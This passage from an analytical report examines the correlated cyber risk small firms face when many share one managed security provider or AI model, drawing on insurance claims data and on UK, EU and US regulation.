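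The existing concentration that Lohn points out is a fair baseline, since a practice without AI would still share Windows and an antivirus program with millions of others. But an AI model usually adds a shared dependency without removing these existing ones.

### What a live service adds

A managed detection and response (MDR) service has other defenses besides its AI model. Fixed rules can block a known malicious program before an AI agent examines it, and analysts may notice attacks the agent misses. Suppose the AI models of two services miss the same 3.7% of attacks, and each service's other defenses catch half of those. If those defenses fail independently, both services miss about 0.9% of attacks. If they catch the same half, perhaps because both companies buy the same list of known threats, both services miss about 1.9%.

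Human analysts reduce the correlation only if they judge for themselves. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people who are supposed to approve an AI system's suggestions may come to rubber-stamp them. If analysts did this, their errors would follow the model's.

A live service can also do better than a test because it has more information. Its analysts can phone the practice to ask whether someone was working late, or check whether the managed service provider (MSP) had planned maintenance that night. Tsegai and colleagues' agents had no such context. But their test began with alerts that detection software had already raised, so it left out attacks that caused no alert.

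Recorded attacks also cannot adapt to the defender. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), for example, does not include attacks designed to evade language models. Real intruders can choose their methods and reuse what works, so a type of attack that the models miss may make up only 1% of a test but a far larger share of actual breaches.

Buyers would struggle to find such a weakness themselves. Reed and colleagues point out that companies further up the AI supply chain may know about a model's failings but keep them confidential, and that some failings appear only when several companies' products interact.

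An MSP or an insurer could learn more by running the same simulated intrusions through two services and counting those that both miss. The test would have to be large. With 54 intrusions and a 10% miss rate for each service, both would miss about 0.5 on average if their misses were independent and about 2 if their misses had a correlation of 0.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 1,000 varied intrusions, the expected numbers would be 10 and 37, far enough apart to show whether the services tend to miss the same intrusions.

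## Data on losses, benefits and market concentration

Insurers' claims records are the main evidence on whether small firms with managed security suffer fewer or milder breaches than similar firms without it. Customers report losses from real intrusions, not simulated ones, and insurers often also know how each customer was protected.

### How often firms make a claim

NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025), from the association of US insurance regulators, counts 4.37 million cyber policies in 2024 and nearly 50,000 claims, or about 1.1 claims for every 100 policies. This rate only approximates the breach rate, because firms do not claim for losses smaller than their deductible and some claims are for privacy lawsuits that did not follow a break-in.

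Even so, 1.1% is well below the 5% yearly risk in the example of the 1,000 dental practices. Suppose a practice on its own has a 1.1% risk, and a shared provider cuts the risk of a separate breach by the same proportion as before, to 0.22%, but still has a 0.5% chance a year of failing with all its clients. Joining then lowers the average number of breaches from 11 a year to about 7, of which 5 come from total failures. In the earlier example, the average fell from 50 to 15. Joining stops being worthwhile once the provider's chance of failure exceeds about 0.9%, compared with about 4% before.

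Many insured firms already have a managed provider, so the risk for a firm without one is probably higher than 1.1%. But if ordinary breaches are rarer than in the example, a provider has fewer of them to prevent, and its own reliability matters more.

### Smaller losses after an attack

The largest reported benefit comes from a survey that Sophos commissioned from the research firm Vanson Bourne in late 2024. Adam describes the results for Sophos in *ROI の定量化* ("Quantifying ROI"). The survey covered 282 insurance claims by 232 organizations with 50 to 3,000 employees. The median claim was $3 million for organizations with only protective software on their computers, $500,000 for those that also ran detection tools themselves, and $75,000 for customers of a managed detection and response (MDR) service. Among MDR customers, 47% recovered fully within a week, compared with 18% of the organizations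 with only protective software.

The analysis adjusted for industry, size and general level of security, which makes it better than a raw comparison. But every organization in it had made a claim, so it cannot show whether MDR customers claim less often. It may also exaggerate the difference in claim size. If a service catches many small intrusions, its customers have more small losses to claim for, which lowers their median claim even if their large losses are as bad as anyone else's. The survey also excluded claims caused by a security vendor's own outage, such as CrowdStrike's, so it measures the benefit of a shared provider but leaves out one of the main risks.

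The $3 million median is hard to reconcile with the records of At-Bay, an American insurer. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one policy in force for one year). The insurer's average claim in 2025 was $221,000, and its average ransomware claim was $508,000. A few huge losses usually pull an average far above the median, which makes a $3 million median even more surprising. Part of the gap may arise because respondents to Sophos's survey reported how much they had claimed, not how much insurers paid. Sophos sells MDR, and Vanson Bourne says the research was also meant to engage the insurance industry, which can steer its customers toward such services.

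At-Bay's own evidence for MDR comes from attacks by Akira, a criminal group responsible for more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025. About 60% of Akira's victims had a leading detection tool. The only victims that escaped full encryption of their files had both such a tool and an MDR service monitoring it around the clock. This is plausible, since two-thirds of the attacks came at night or on weekends, and many went from break-in to encryption within hours or minutes.

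At-Bay does not say how many of the encrypted firms also had MDR. If five victims escaped encryption and all five had MDR, another 20 with MDR may still have been encrypted. At-Bay also sells MDR and reports that none of its MDR customers made an Akira claim in 2025, but it does not say how many it has. Akira accounted for roughly 1 in 15 of all At-Bay's claims. If its policyholders claim about as often as American firms in general, about 1 in 1,300 would make an Akira claim in a year. A group of 1,000 customers with no special protection would then have nearly an even chance of making no Akira claims that year.

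It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the service and how much from the software. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, Adam Tyra of At-Bay says MDR has no close substitute, but also that firms not ready for it can get almost the same protection from an effective detection tool. If he is right about the tool, a firm able to run one well could avoid giving an outside company standing access to its systems, though a dental practice with nobody on duty at night probably could not.

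According to Insurance Business' *One ransomware crew now drives half of all cyber claims*, At-Bay has said that MDR could have prevented or limited more than half of its claims over two years. This is a seller's estimate of what would have happened, and it seems high. About 30% of At-Bay's claims are for financial fraud, in which an employee typically sends money to a criminal after a convincing email. Ransomware, where the evidence for MDR is strongest, makes up about 16% of claims and 37% of their total cost. Preventing all ransomware would be a large benefit, but much smaller than the four-fifths reduction in separate breaches assumed in the dental example.

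### Who buys protection

Coalition, another American insurer, reports that its customers with MDR had fewer and less serious incidents and a median response time half as long. Dark Reading's *Insurers Use Claims Data to Recommend Cybersecurity Technologies* gives no sample size for this analysis. Coalition offers discounts to customers with MDR, so it has a reason to publicize results that justify them. But an insurer would lose money by giving discounts for useless protection, so the discounts are some evidence that MDR works.

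Selection is the greatest problem with all these comparisons, because firms that buy protection may already differ from firms that do not. Suppose that 500 careful practices have a 2% yearly risk of a breach, 500 careless ones have an 8% risk, and MDR has no effect. If 80% of the careful practices and 20% of the careless ones buy it, the average risk is 3.2% among buyers and 6.8% among the others. An insurer would see about half as many breaches among buyers and might credit MDR for the difference.

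Selection can also hide a real benefit of protection, because some firms buy it only after an attack. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2025) analyzed official surveys covering 8,377 Canadian firms in 2021. Firms with one or two security employees were about 7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than firms with none. The employees may have noticed more incidents, or firms may have hired them in response to one.

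Jasiak and colleagues, who sell no security products, found no link between having a security consultant and reporting an incident, after allowing for size, industry and technology. A consultant is not necessarily a managed provider, and the estimate is imprecise. If firms without a consultant had an 18% chance of an incident, the result would be compatible with a chance of about 12% to 26% for firms with one. That range includes a moderate benefit but not a fivefold reduction like the one in the dental example, although selection or better detection could have masked a reduction that large.

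An insurer could settle much of this by giving free managed detection and response (MDR) to a randomly chosen half of a group of customers. If 1.1% of customers normally claim each year and MDR halves that, a one-year trial with about 4,200 firms in each half would have a good chance of detecting the difference. At-Bay's records cover about 12 times as many policy years as such a trial would need. But the trial would almost certainly not include a year in which the MDR service failed, so it could measure MDR's ordinary benefit but not the losses from such a failure.

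### What counts of clients leave out

The harm from a provider's failure depends on how many clients it has, but the published counts are hard to compare. Sophos' *Recovery Costs from Cyberattacks Outpace Insurance Coverage* (2024) gives a total of more than 600,000 organizations across all the company's products, but only 40,000 customers had its MDR service in 2026. Kaseya's customers managed the computers of 800,000 to 1 million small businesses in 2021, and Huntress now protects more than 285,000 organizations. These totals cannot be added together because one dental practice could have a Sophos firewall, computers that its managed service provider (MSP) controls with Kaseya's software, and monitoring by Huntress.

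Lopez and Nkameni cite an industry report in which five companies had more than 95% of the cloud computing market in 2022. No comparable figure is available for the security tools and AI models that small firms depend on through their providers.

A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares. It equals the chance that two clients picked at random have the same supplier. For ten MSPs of equal size, it is

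10 × 0.1² = 0.10.

Now suppose that seven of the ten use one brand of remote-management software and three use another. Measured by software, concentration is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

If ten managed service providers (MSPs) all resell security services built on one AI model, concentration measured by model is 1, the maximum, even though a dentist choosing among them would see a competitive market. Two dentists with different MSPs would certainly share a model and probably share a tool.

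Even large organizations struggle to see these lower layers. In the Brookings Institution podcast *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk*, Pell, Burley and Siers (2026) discuss interviews with 15 senior security and technology leaders. One said, "I have no way of knowing my impact radius." The interviewees considered the number of vendors an incomplete measure of risk because it leaves out the vendors' own suppliers. They also thought using too many vendors was risky, because the products may not work together and can leave gaps. The sample is small, but a dental practice is unlikely to know more about its suppliers' suppliers than these leaders do.

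### Shared dependencies in the claims

Insurers can see some of the lower layers because they scan their customers' systems and record what technology each victim had. In 2025, one in three of At-Bay's ransomware claims started with a SonicWall device, which lets employees connect to the office network remotely. The ransomware group Akira began to target these devices in July, and ransomware claims more than doubled between the second and third quarters. The victims included manufacturers, builders and law firms. Counting their MSPs would not have revealed that they shared this equipment. At-Bay does not say how many of its customers had such a device, so the claims do not show how much riskier those customers were than others.

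At-Bay also counts claims for "indirect ransomware", where a firm suffers a loss because of an attack on its vendor or customer. These made up about 2% of all claims in 2022, 9% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 1% in 2025. The insurer links the high figures to the mass exploitation of the file-transfer software MOVEit in 2023 and a 2024 attack on CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers. By contrast, claims for financial fraud, which usually affects one firm at a time, were almost as frequent in 2023 as in 2025. Anyone who used only the 2022 or 2025 figure for indirect ransomware would underestimate the risk from supplier failures.

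Data on how often managed providers fail are much weaker. The security company CyberSmart surveyed 250 leaders of British MSPs in 2024, and 87% said their company had suffered at least one data breach in the previous year, according to ITPro's *MSP security confidence remains high despite facing a torrent of cyber threats*. Most of these breaches cannot have reached all of a provider's clients, because failures on that scale would be in the news constantly. The 0.5% in the dental example would be right if about 1 in 175 of the breached providers failed all its clients in a given year, but the survey can't be used to check this.

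### An attack on a supplier to banks

Economists have measured the effects of one supplier's failure in American banking much more carefully. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) studies a cyberattack that forced a technology supplier offline for several days. Only some banks used the supplier to send payments, so the attack created a natural experiment, meaning that researchers could compare affected and unaffected banks without having arranged the disruption themselves. Kotidis and Schreft used confidential daily data to follow the disruption from the supplier's customers to other banks.

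The supplier's customers had trouble sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time each day. Backup plans at the banks and the supplier more than halved this effect. Large banks coped better than small ones.

Banks with no direct exposure to the attack then received less money than usual and risked running short for their own payments. According to an earlier version of the study, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022), banks with enough reserves used them. Among the others, smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve and larger ones borrowed from other banks. These steps, together with payments after business hours, kept the shortage from spreading further.

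The result on backup plans is encouraging for small firms because it comes from a real failure in which many organizations needed their plans on the same day. But the small banks' worse performance suggests that a firm of 20 people would gain less from a backup plan than the average bank. A dentist also cannot see a whole day's patients after closing time, the way a bank can send delayed payments in the evening. And the supplier was offline for only a few days, while about one in ten ransomware incidents in At-Bay's records caused more than 30 days of downtime.

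Spillovers would also be harder to absorb. The other banks could borrow until the delayed payments arrived, but a dental laboratory would permanently lose some of its missed orders. Finally, the study measures the harm done when a supplier is unavailable. Backup plans for sending payments would not help against an intruder who used a provider's standing access to enter its clients' systems.

### Why losses that come together are expensive to insure

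An insurer can promise to pay for large losses because its customers rarely suffer them at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers only the 1,000 dental practices, with the original breach risks, and pays $100,000 per breach. It holds enough capital to survive a year of losses so high that they are expected only once in 200 years, and its investors want an 8% annual return on that capital. Each practice's premium has to cover its expected loss and its share of that return.

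| Arrangement | Expected loss per practice | Total claims in a 1-in-200 year | Capital beyond expected losses | Premium per practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each practice on its own | $5,000 | $6.8 million | $1.8 million | About $5,100 |
| Ten independent providers | $1,500 | About $11 million | About $10 million | About $2,300 |
| One provider | $1,500 | $100 million | $98.5 million | About $9,400 |

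A single provider cuts each practice's expected loss by 70% but nearly doubles the cost of insurance. Insurance is cheapest with ten independent providers. Real insurers also cover risks such as house fires and car accidents and can back them all with the same capital, so the premium with one provider would be lower than in the table. This works only if cyber losses are small compared with the insurer's other business. Otherwise, the insurer has to limit its payments or refuse to cover shared failures, leaving practices to bear the uncovered losses.

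Lopez and Nkameni studied the problem using an artificial portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized firms that depended on five cloud companies. They took many of their values from a 2018 report by the Lloyd's insurance market and chose others as plausible assumptions, because insurers have too little data on large cloud failures to estimate these values. In the main scenario, an outage lasted two days on average and cost each firm about €2,300 to €3,100 a day. The insurer Allianz supported Lopez's research.

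They then calculated which mix of customers would suit the insurer best. In most versions, the largest share went to firms that used the least reliable cloud company, which had an 81% yearly chance of interrupting a given customer's service. In the model, premiums rise in proportion to expected losses, so customers of unreliable suppliers bring in more profit in ordinary years. An insurer that cared more about surviving a total outage would reduce its exposure to the suppliers whose failure would cost it most. The calculation doesn't describe any actual cloud company, but it shows how an insurer could price each customer correctly and still increase its own losses from a common failure.

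In one version of the model, backup plans nearly halved losses for the firms whose plans started during the outage, from about €9,900 to about €5,300 on average. An insurer that compared average claims would have missed most of this benefit, because the other firms lost only about €6,200. Short outages often end before a plan can start, so the firms whose plans started had outages twice as long as the others.

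### Insurers that supply security themselves

Some insurers now sell or include protection as well as pricing the risk. Expert Insights' *Cyber Insurers Now Supply Managed Security to 35% of Outsourcing US SMBs* (2026) reports a survey by ESET, which sells security software. ESET (2026) describes the sample as hundreds of small and medium-sized businesses in the United States and Canada. According to ESET, the survey's global edition has 4,400 respondents from organizations with 25 to 1,000 devices. If the same limits applied in North America, a dental practice with a dozen computers would have been too small to take part.

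The percentages below are for firms that outsource at least part of their security. The Canadian figures come from Outsource Accelerator.

| Outside supplier | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 35% | 27% |
| Traditional MSP | 27% | 38% |
| MSP or security provider whose service includes MDR | 17% | 27% |
| Separate MDR company | 21% | 8% |

Insurers are the largest category in the United States only because the survey splits managed providers into two, which together account for 44% of outsourcing firms there and 65% in Canada. Insurers also influence firms that buy security from other providers. Expert Insights reports that 55% of insured American firms in the survey had policies that required them to install particular tools, usually continuous monitoring or MDR.

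An insurer has a stronger reason than an ordinary MSP to prevent a total failure. In the earlier example, the MSP did not buy precautions costing $200,000 a year because it would have owed its clients at most $6 million. An insurer that had promised each of the 1,000 clients up to $100,000 could owe $100 million, so the precautions would save it $500,000 a year on average, provided it had enough money to pay such claims.

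The arrangement also makes clients depend on one company for both security and insurance. If the insurer's MDR service failed, all its clients could need repairs and payments at once, and the insurer might be unable to provide either. Expert Insights warns of such correlated losses. It also quotes Tony Anscombe of ESET, a security vendor that would benefit if insurers offered more security products, as saying that they typically offer a limited choice.

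Claims data may further reduce the number of suppliers that firms choose from. Coalition found that customers using Google's office software made fraud claims at 43% of the rate of those using Microsoft's, according to Dark Reading, and At-Bay found a similar gap. Some of the gap may exist because different kinds of firms prefer each product. If insurers use such figures to move everyone to the product with the best record, average losses may fall while more firms come to depend on one supplier. Claims data would barely reflect the risk of that supplier failing completely, because such failures are rare.

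Firms' statements about themselves are not much help either. In the survey, 72% of American and 66% of Canadian firms worried about relying on a single security vendor, but a worried firm may still choose the vendor its insurer recommends. Among American firms with several breaches in the past year, 52% were very confident in their resilience, a higher proportion than among firms with one breach or none. Expert Insights suggests that insurers had made many of these firms install better protection after the earlier attacks. The firms may also be confident because they learned that they could survive a breach, which does not show that their defenses are good.

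An insurer that also supplies the monitoring has a conflict of interest after a breach. It has to decide whether to pay a claim for a breach that its own analysts' mistake may have caused, and the policyholder may have no independent record of what those analysts saw.

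## What regulators have concluded and required

Unlike an insurer, which can set conditions only for its policyholders, a government can set them for every provider in the country. The British government plans to regulate the larger managed service providers (MSPs) through the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which it introduced in November 2025. The Bill was still going through Parliament on December 5, 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on December 7. Once it passes, the government must still make further regulations before the duties on MSPs take effect.

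### Why Britain decided to regulate providers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sets out the government's case in its impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Much like the economists, the department argues that an MSP does not bear all the harm that an attack on it causes, and that clients often cannot tell how secure their suppliers are. In an official survey, only 14% of British businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 7% had looked further down the supply chain.

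The evidence of harm comes mainly from individual cases. In Operation Cloud Hopper, a group that Britain attributes to China's Ministry of State Security broke into managed service providers (MSPs) to steal secrets from them and their clients around the world. In May 2024, intruders used an MSP to reach the Ministry of Defence's payroll, putting the personal data of about 270,000 serving and former military personnel at risk, according to the UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025). A month later, ransomware at Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures.

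These cases show that one supplier's failure can harm many people, but not how often MSPs fail or whether clients would have had fewer breaches without them. Most of the victims were large organizations. The department reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, but it does not say how many went through a provider.

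### Which providers the Bill covers

The Bill defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT systems, under a contract, by a company that has access to them, whether it works on site or remotely. The definition covers helpdesks, backups and security monitoring, so it applies to managed detection and response (MDR) providers as well as ordinary MSPs.

The Bill exempts small companies. British rules have followed the European definition of these as companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Frontier Economics, which studied the market for the government, counted 12,867 managed service providers active or registered in Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects the Bill to regulate 556 to 1,019 of them for the first time, with a central estimate of 788, or about 6%.

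Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes external research on the Managed Service Provider market* explains the range. Of the 1,214 UK-based providers that meet the definition, about 658 are cloud companies that existing rules cover, which leaves 556. Globally, 2,381 providers meet the definition and 1,362 of those are cloud companies, which leaves 1,019. Even with the cloud companies included, more than 10,000 MSPs, at least four-fifths of the total, would be exempt.

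Many of the exempt companies are probably the kind that a dental practice hires. The hypothetical MSP with 1,000 clients each paying $6,000 a year would be exempt if it had 40 staff, because its turnover is only $6 million, but its failure would affect 1,000 firms. The threshold is based on staff and finances, not the number of clients. If AI lets the same 40 people look after more clients, the company's failure would do more harm, but the company may stay below the threshold.

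Platform vendors are a second gap. A company that sells software as a product is not an MSP under the Bill, even if it sometimes sends updates remotely. The existing rules cover larger cloud services, and a vendor's hosted product may count as one. But software that MSPs run on their own servers, as in the Kaseya attack, would be more likely to fall outside both sets of rules.

### Critical suppliers

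The Bill could close both gaps. Regulators could designate a company of any size as a critical supplier if an incident there could disrupt essential, digital or managed services and seriously harm the economy or daily life. A company that makes remote-management software or a foundation model might qualify. But the supplier must serve organizations the rules already cover, so a vendor whose customers were all exempt MSPs would probably not qualify, even if many dental practices depended on it.

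The department expects regulators to designate between 56 and 130 suppliers to essential services, an estimate it extrapolated from the answers of two of the 13 regulators. It could not estimate how many small managed service providers (MSPs) would be designated. Designation will have no effect until the government decides what duties designated suppliers will have.

Parliament has also debated dependence on particular suppliers. In June 2026 the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that later amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Such a power could itself cause a correlated failure. If ministers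 restricted a widely used vendor at short notice, all its customers would need a replacement at once, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026.

An amendment of October 19 deals with AI directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations are to set out the details.

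### Reports within 24 and 72 hours

A provider would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It would then have to identify and notify the customers likely to have been harmed.

A client might therefore hear nothing official for three days. The ScreenConnect attack of November 2026 compromised its known victims within 90 minutes, so a notice on this timetable would not have protected them, though it could have helped them look for an intruder who had stayed behind. A notice also helps only if clients believe it. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of British adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer, which commissioned the survey, sells email software.

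Existing British rules produced only 13 incident reports in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. The department blames a narrow definition, under which an incident counts only if it seriously interrupts an essential service. The mass theft of data through the file-transfer software MOVEit in 2023 did not count. The Bill would also require reports of incidents that could have caused an interruption or that compromise data.

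The number of reports to expect is uncertain. The department assumes seven a year from each newly covered MSP and says it derived this from reports under the existing rules. But 22 reports from about 1,128 regulated organizations would be about one for every 50 organizations. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated cost hardly changes, because the department values the work on each report at £89. An error would matter more to the regulator, which would receive about 5,500 reports a year from 788 MSPs if the assumption were right.

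### What the rules cost and what they might prevent

The department estimates the cost to MSPs at £796 million over ten years, excluding the cost of reporting. Each company would initially spend about £73,000, mostly on physical security, and then about £93,000 a year on cybersecurity and compliance. These figures come largely from surveys of digital companies already covered by the existing rules, not MSPs.

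The department gives no monetary value for the benefits because it does not know how many attacks the rules would prevent. Earlier official reviews had found too little evidence that the existing rules, in force since 2018, had reduced the number of incidents. The department instead calculates how many attacks the new rules would have to prevent to break even. MSPs and data centers would together spend about £120 million a year, and an attack costs a large company in the information sector about £1.1 million, so the break-even point is about 109 attacks a year. That is one for every eight companies newly covered, which seems a lot.

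However, the calculation leaves out the clients' losses, which were the main reason to regulate MSPs. The consultancy KPMG, working for the department, estimated that a significant attack costs the average British business £194,729. If each prevented attack also spared 80 clients that loss, the number of clients Progressive Computing had in 2021, the rules would need to prevent about seven attacks a year to cover their cost. If each client lost only a tenth as much, they would need to prevent about 45. The case for the rules therefore depends on how often an attack on an MSP spreads to its clients, which the department did not estimate.

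### Rules for providers in the EU and the United States

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to adopt by October 2024, names managed service providers and managed security service providers. Its size limits are similar to the British Bill's, and it has the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines, followed by a final report within a month. Member states can include a smaller company if, for example, its failure could create systemic risk. Providers must also manage risks from their own suppliers, and their directors can be liable for neglecting these duties. British lawmakers have considered similar liability, as the title of SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* indicates.

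The United States has no general federal security law for MSPs, so an MSP's federal duties depend on what kind of client it serves. A dental practice that bills insurers electronically comes under the health-privacy law HIPAA. An MSP that handles the practice's patient records must follow HIPAA's security rules itself, whatever its size, and report a breach to the practice within 60 days. The same duties apply to subcontractors that handle the records, such as a backup company. The MSP would have far fewer federal duties if its client were a small manufacturer.

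Tax preparers and some other small financial firms must choose providers that can protect customers' data, require that protection by contract, and periodically check that it is adequate. This leaves the checking to the small firms, which are the least able to do it. Federal bank regulators, by contrast, can examine a bank's technology suppliers themselves. Louisiana requires managed service providers that serve public bodies to register with the state and report incidents.

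Official guidance goes further than the law. In May 2022, CISA and security agencies in four other countries advised MSPs to require a second proof of identity at sign-in, give each account no more access than it needs, and avoid using the same administrator credentials for several clients. The agencies also advised clients to make sure their contracts required such measures. This advice is sensible but voluntary, and businesses are often unaware of voluntary advice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that only 12% of British businesses had heard of two of the government's main security schemes.

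### How financial regulators reach the suppliers

Financial regulators assume that systems will fail. As Shelby explains, British financial firms must identify their important services, set the longest tolerable interruption to each, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, imposes similar requirements on financial firms and lets European authorities directly oversee those firms' most critical technology suppliers.

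DORA also requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. The authorities used these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee. This meant they could measure dependence, whereas the British government had to extrapolate from two regulators. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, all of which sell AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

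In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published their rules for such companies in November 2024. When Shelby wrote in July 2026, commentators still only expected large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated.

Official evidence on AI covers firms' dependence on it rather than failures. In a survey published in 2024, about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI, and foundation models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. Such surveys can show how many firms use a model, but not how many would have to stop work without it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a potential source of systemic risk.

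| Rules | Small MSPs | Platform vendors and AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| UK Bill | Exempt unless designated | If designated, or if they run a larger cloud service |
| EU NIS2 | Mostly exempt | If they run a larger cloud or managed service |
| EU DORA | Only through contracts with financial firms | If designated |
| UK critical third parties regime | Very unlikely to qualify | If designated |
| US health-privacy rules | Covered if they handle patient records | Covered if they handle patient records |

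A dental practice may benefit indirectly from the financial rules. If supervisors make Microsoft's cloud more reliable for banks, it becomes more reliable for dentists too. But a financial regulator would have little interest in a remote-management vendor that thousands of small firms depend on but few banks do.

### Reducing the chance of failure, or its reach

In the example of the 1,000 dental practices, a single provider's failures caused an average of about 128 practice-weeks of closure a year. The table shows roughly how four changes meant as remedies would affect that average. The size of each change is invented.

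| Change | Practices that one failure reaches | Average closure, in practice-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 128 |
| Better precautions halve the chance of failure | 1,000 | 64 |
| Twice as many technicians | 1,000 | 65 |
| Ten equal, independent providers | 100 | 15 |
| One provider, but an intruder can reach only a tenth of its clients | 100 | 1.5 |

Limiting how many practices one failure can reach reduces the number of victims and shortens the queue for repairs. Halving that number therefore cuts the average closure by about three-quarters, while halving the chance of failure cuts it only by half. Limiting access within one provider also works better than splitting the clients among ten, because ten providers together fail ten times as often.

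An MSP could limit how many clients an attack reaches by opening its access to each client for only one hour a day, at a different time for each. A 90-minute attack through its console, like the one through ScreenConnect, could then reach about 104 of 1,000 clients. But an intruder who went unnoticed for a whole day could still reach them all. An MDR service has to act at any hour, but it could have permission to lock accounts without being able to install software or read files. Chen and Anwar similarly recommend that a supplier hold no more data than it needs.

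Limits on standing access have more direct support from actual attacks than any other remedy. In 2025, Okta avoided harm because it accepted Drift's credentials only from approved IP addresses. The British Bill requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures from MSPs and leaves the details to later regulations, so it is unclear whether MSPs will have to adopt such limits.

### Standards, supervision and liability

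Minimum standards help buyers who cannot tell a careful provider from a careless one. They work best when an inspector can check compliance easily, for example by trying to sign in to a console without a second proof of identity. They work less well for habits such as installing fixes promptly. Chen and Anwar point out that clients seldom use their contractual right to audit a supplier, so a provider that becomes less careful after its inspection may go unnoticed for a long time.

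The evidence that standards reduce harm is limited. In a 2022 review that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites, 71% of operators of essential services said their boards had become more supportive of security. That support may well lead to better protection, but the figure reflects operators' opinions of their boards rather than the number of breaches.

Direct supervision is more promising than contracts when suppliers are too powerful for their customers to bargain with. The department concluded that contracts could not solve this problem even for operators of essential services, so they are very unlikely to solve it for a small organization such as a dental practice. A supervisor could ask simple but important questions, such as whether a vendor sends new rules to a few computers first, which CrowdStrike did not do in July 2024. But a supervisor would probably not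 have found the missing 21st value that CrowdStrike's own tests overlooked.

Liability gives providers a financial reason to take care, though contract caps and bankruptcy limit how much they would pay. AI complicates liability further. Reed and colleagues argue that responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen it, and that many mistakes by autonomous AI are hard to foresee. The developer of an AI model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and a security company using the model may not know those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the company that uses the AI, but also hold its suppliers responsible for the risks they create and can control. Microsoft, which develops and sells AI, funded the research.

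This would suit the dental practice better than suing its MSP for a fault in a model the MSP had never heard of. Someone would still have to establish whose mistake caused the breach. Regulators can also fine a provider, which encourages care but does not compensate its clients. A large fine straight after a failure could leave the provider with less money for repairs.

### Preparing for a failure that happens anyway

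Recovery plans address the shortage of help when everyone needs it at once. There is good evidence for them: when a supplier to American banks went offline, backup plans more than halved the effect on payments. Exit plans set out how a client would move to another provider if its supplier closed or withdrew its product. The dental practice's exit plan could be as simple as keeping its own copy of the administrator passwords and disk-recovery keys. An exit plan can help one client leave in an orderly way, but 1,000 clients leaving together would overwhelm the other providers.

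A stress test could reveal that problem in advance. A regulator might ask each MSP how long it would take to restore all its clients if they failed on the same morning. Progressive Computing would have had to answer at least 17 days, even with more than 50 outside volunteers. The regulator would have to test the MSPs' plans together, because if ten MSPs each planned to call on the same 50 people, each plan would look sound by itself.

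Such a test would also need to cover an AI model that gets worse without anyone noticing. Shelby suggests deciding in advance how wrong a model may be before the service counts as failed. An MDR company could set that limit using simulated intrusions. If its AI normally missed 10% of them, for example, the company might switch to its fallback once the rate reached 15%.

Incident reports let someone see what separate breaches have in common, but only if they name the tools and models involved as well as the victim. The exemption for small MSPs also weakens this remedy, since most companies that serve small firms would send no reports. A short form with the supplier's name and the number of clients affected might take a small MSP a few minutes, far less time than full compliance would.

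### Caps on concentration

None of these laws limits how many customers one supplier may have. Under DORA, financial firms must consider whether a new contract would leave them too dependent on one supplier, but they may still sign it.

A cap would be hard to design. Capping each MSP's market share would not reduce the MSPs' reliance on the same software and AI models. Capping each model's share would, but it would force some security companies to use a model they considered worse, and the loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the gain from variety.

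Attackers also seem to reach only some of the providers that share a tool, so a cap on tools might prevent less harm than it appears to. A milder version would impose stricter duties on a supplier as it gains clients, much as Haldane and May proposed for banks. A supplier could keep growing if it became correspondingly harder to break into. Regulators would need to know how many clients each supplier has, including those it reaches through MSPs, and no regulator has that count for small firms.

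### Whether regulation increases concentration

Compliance costs that do not rise with a company's size favor large companies. The department assumes the same cost for every managed service provider (MSP). A yearly cost of £93,000 is about 1% of turnover for a provider just above the €10 million threshold and about 0.1% for one ten times as large. This difference follows from the department's assumption and is not evidence of what small providers actually spend.

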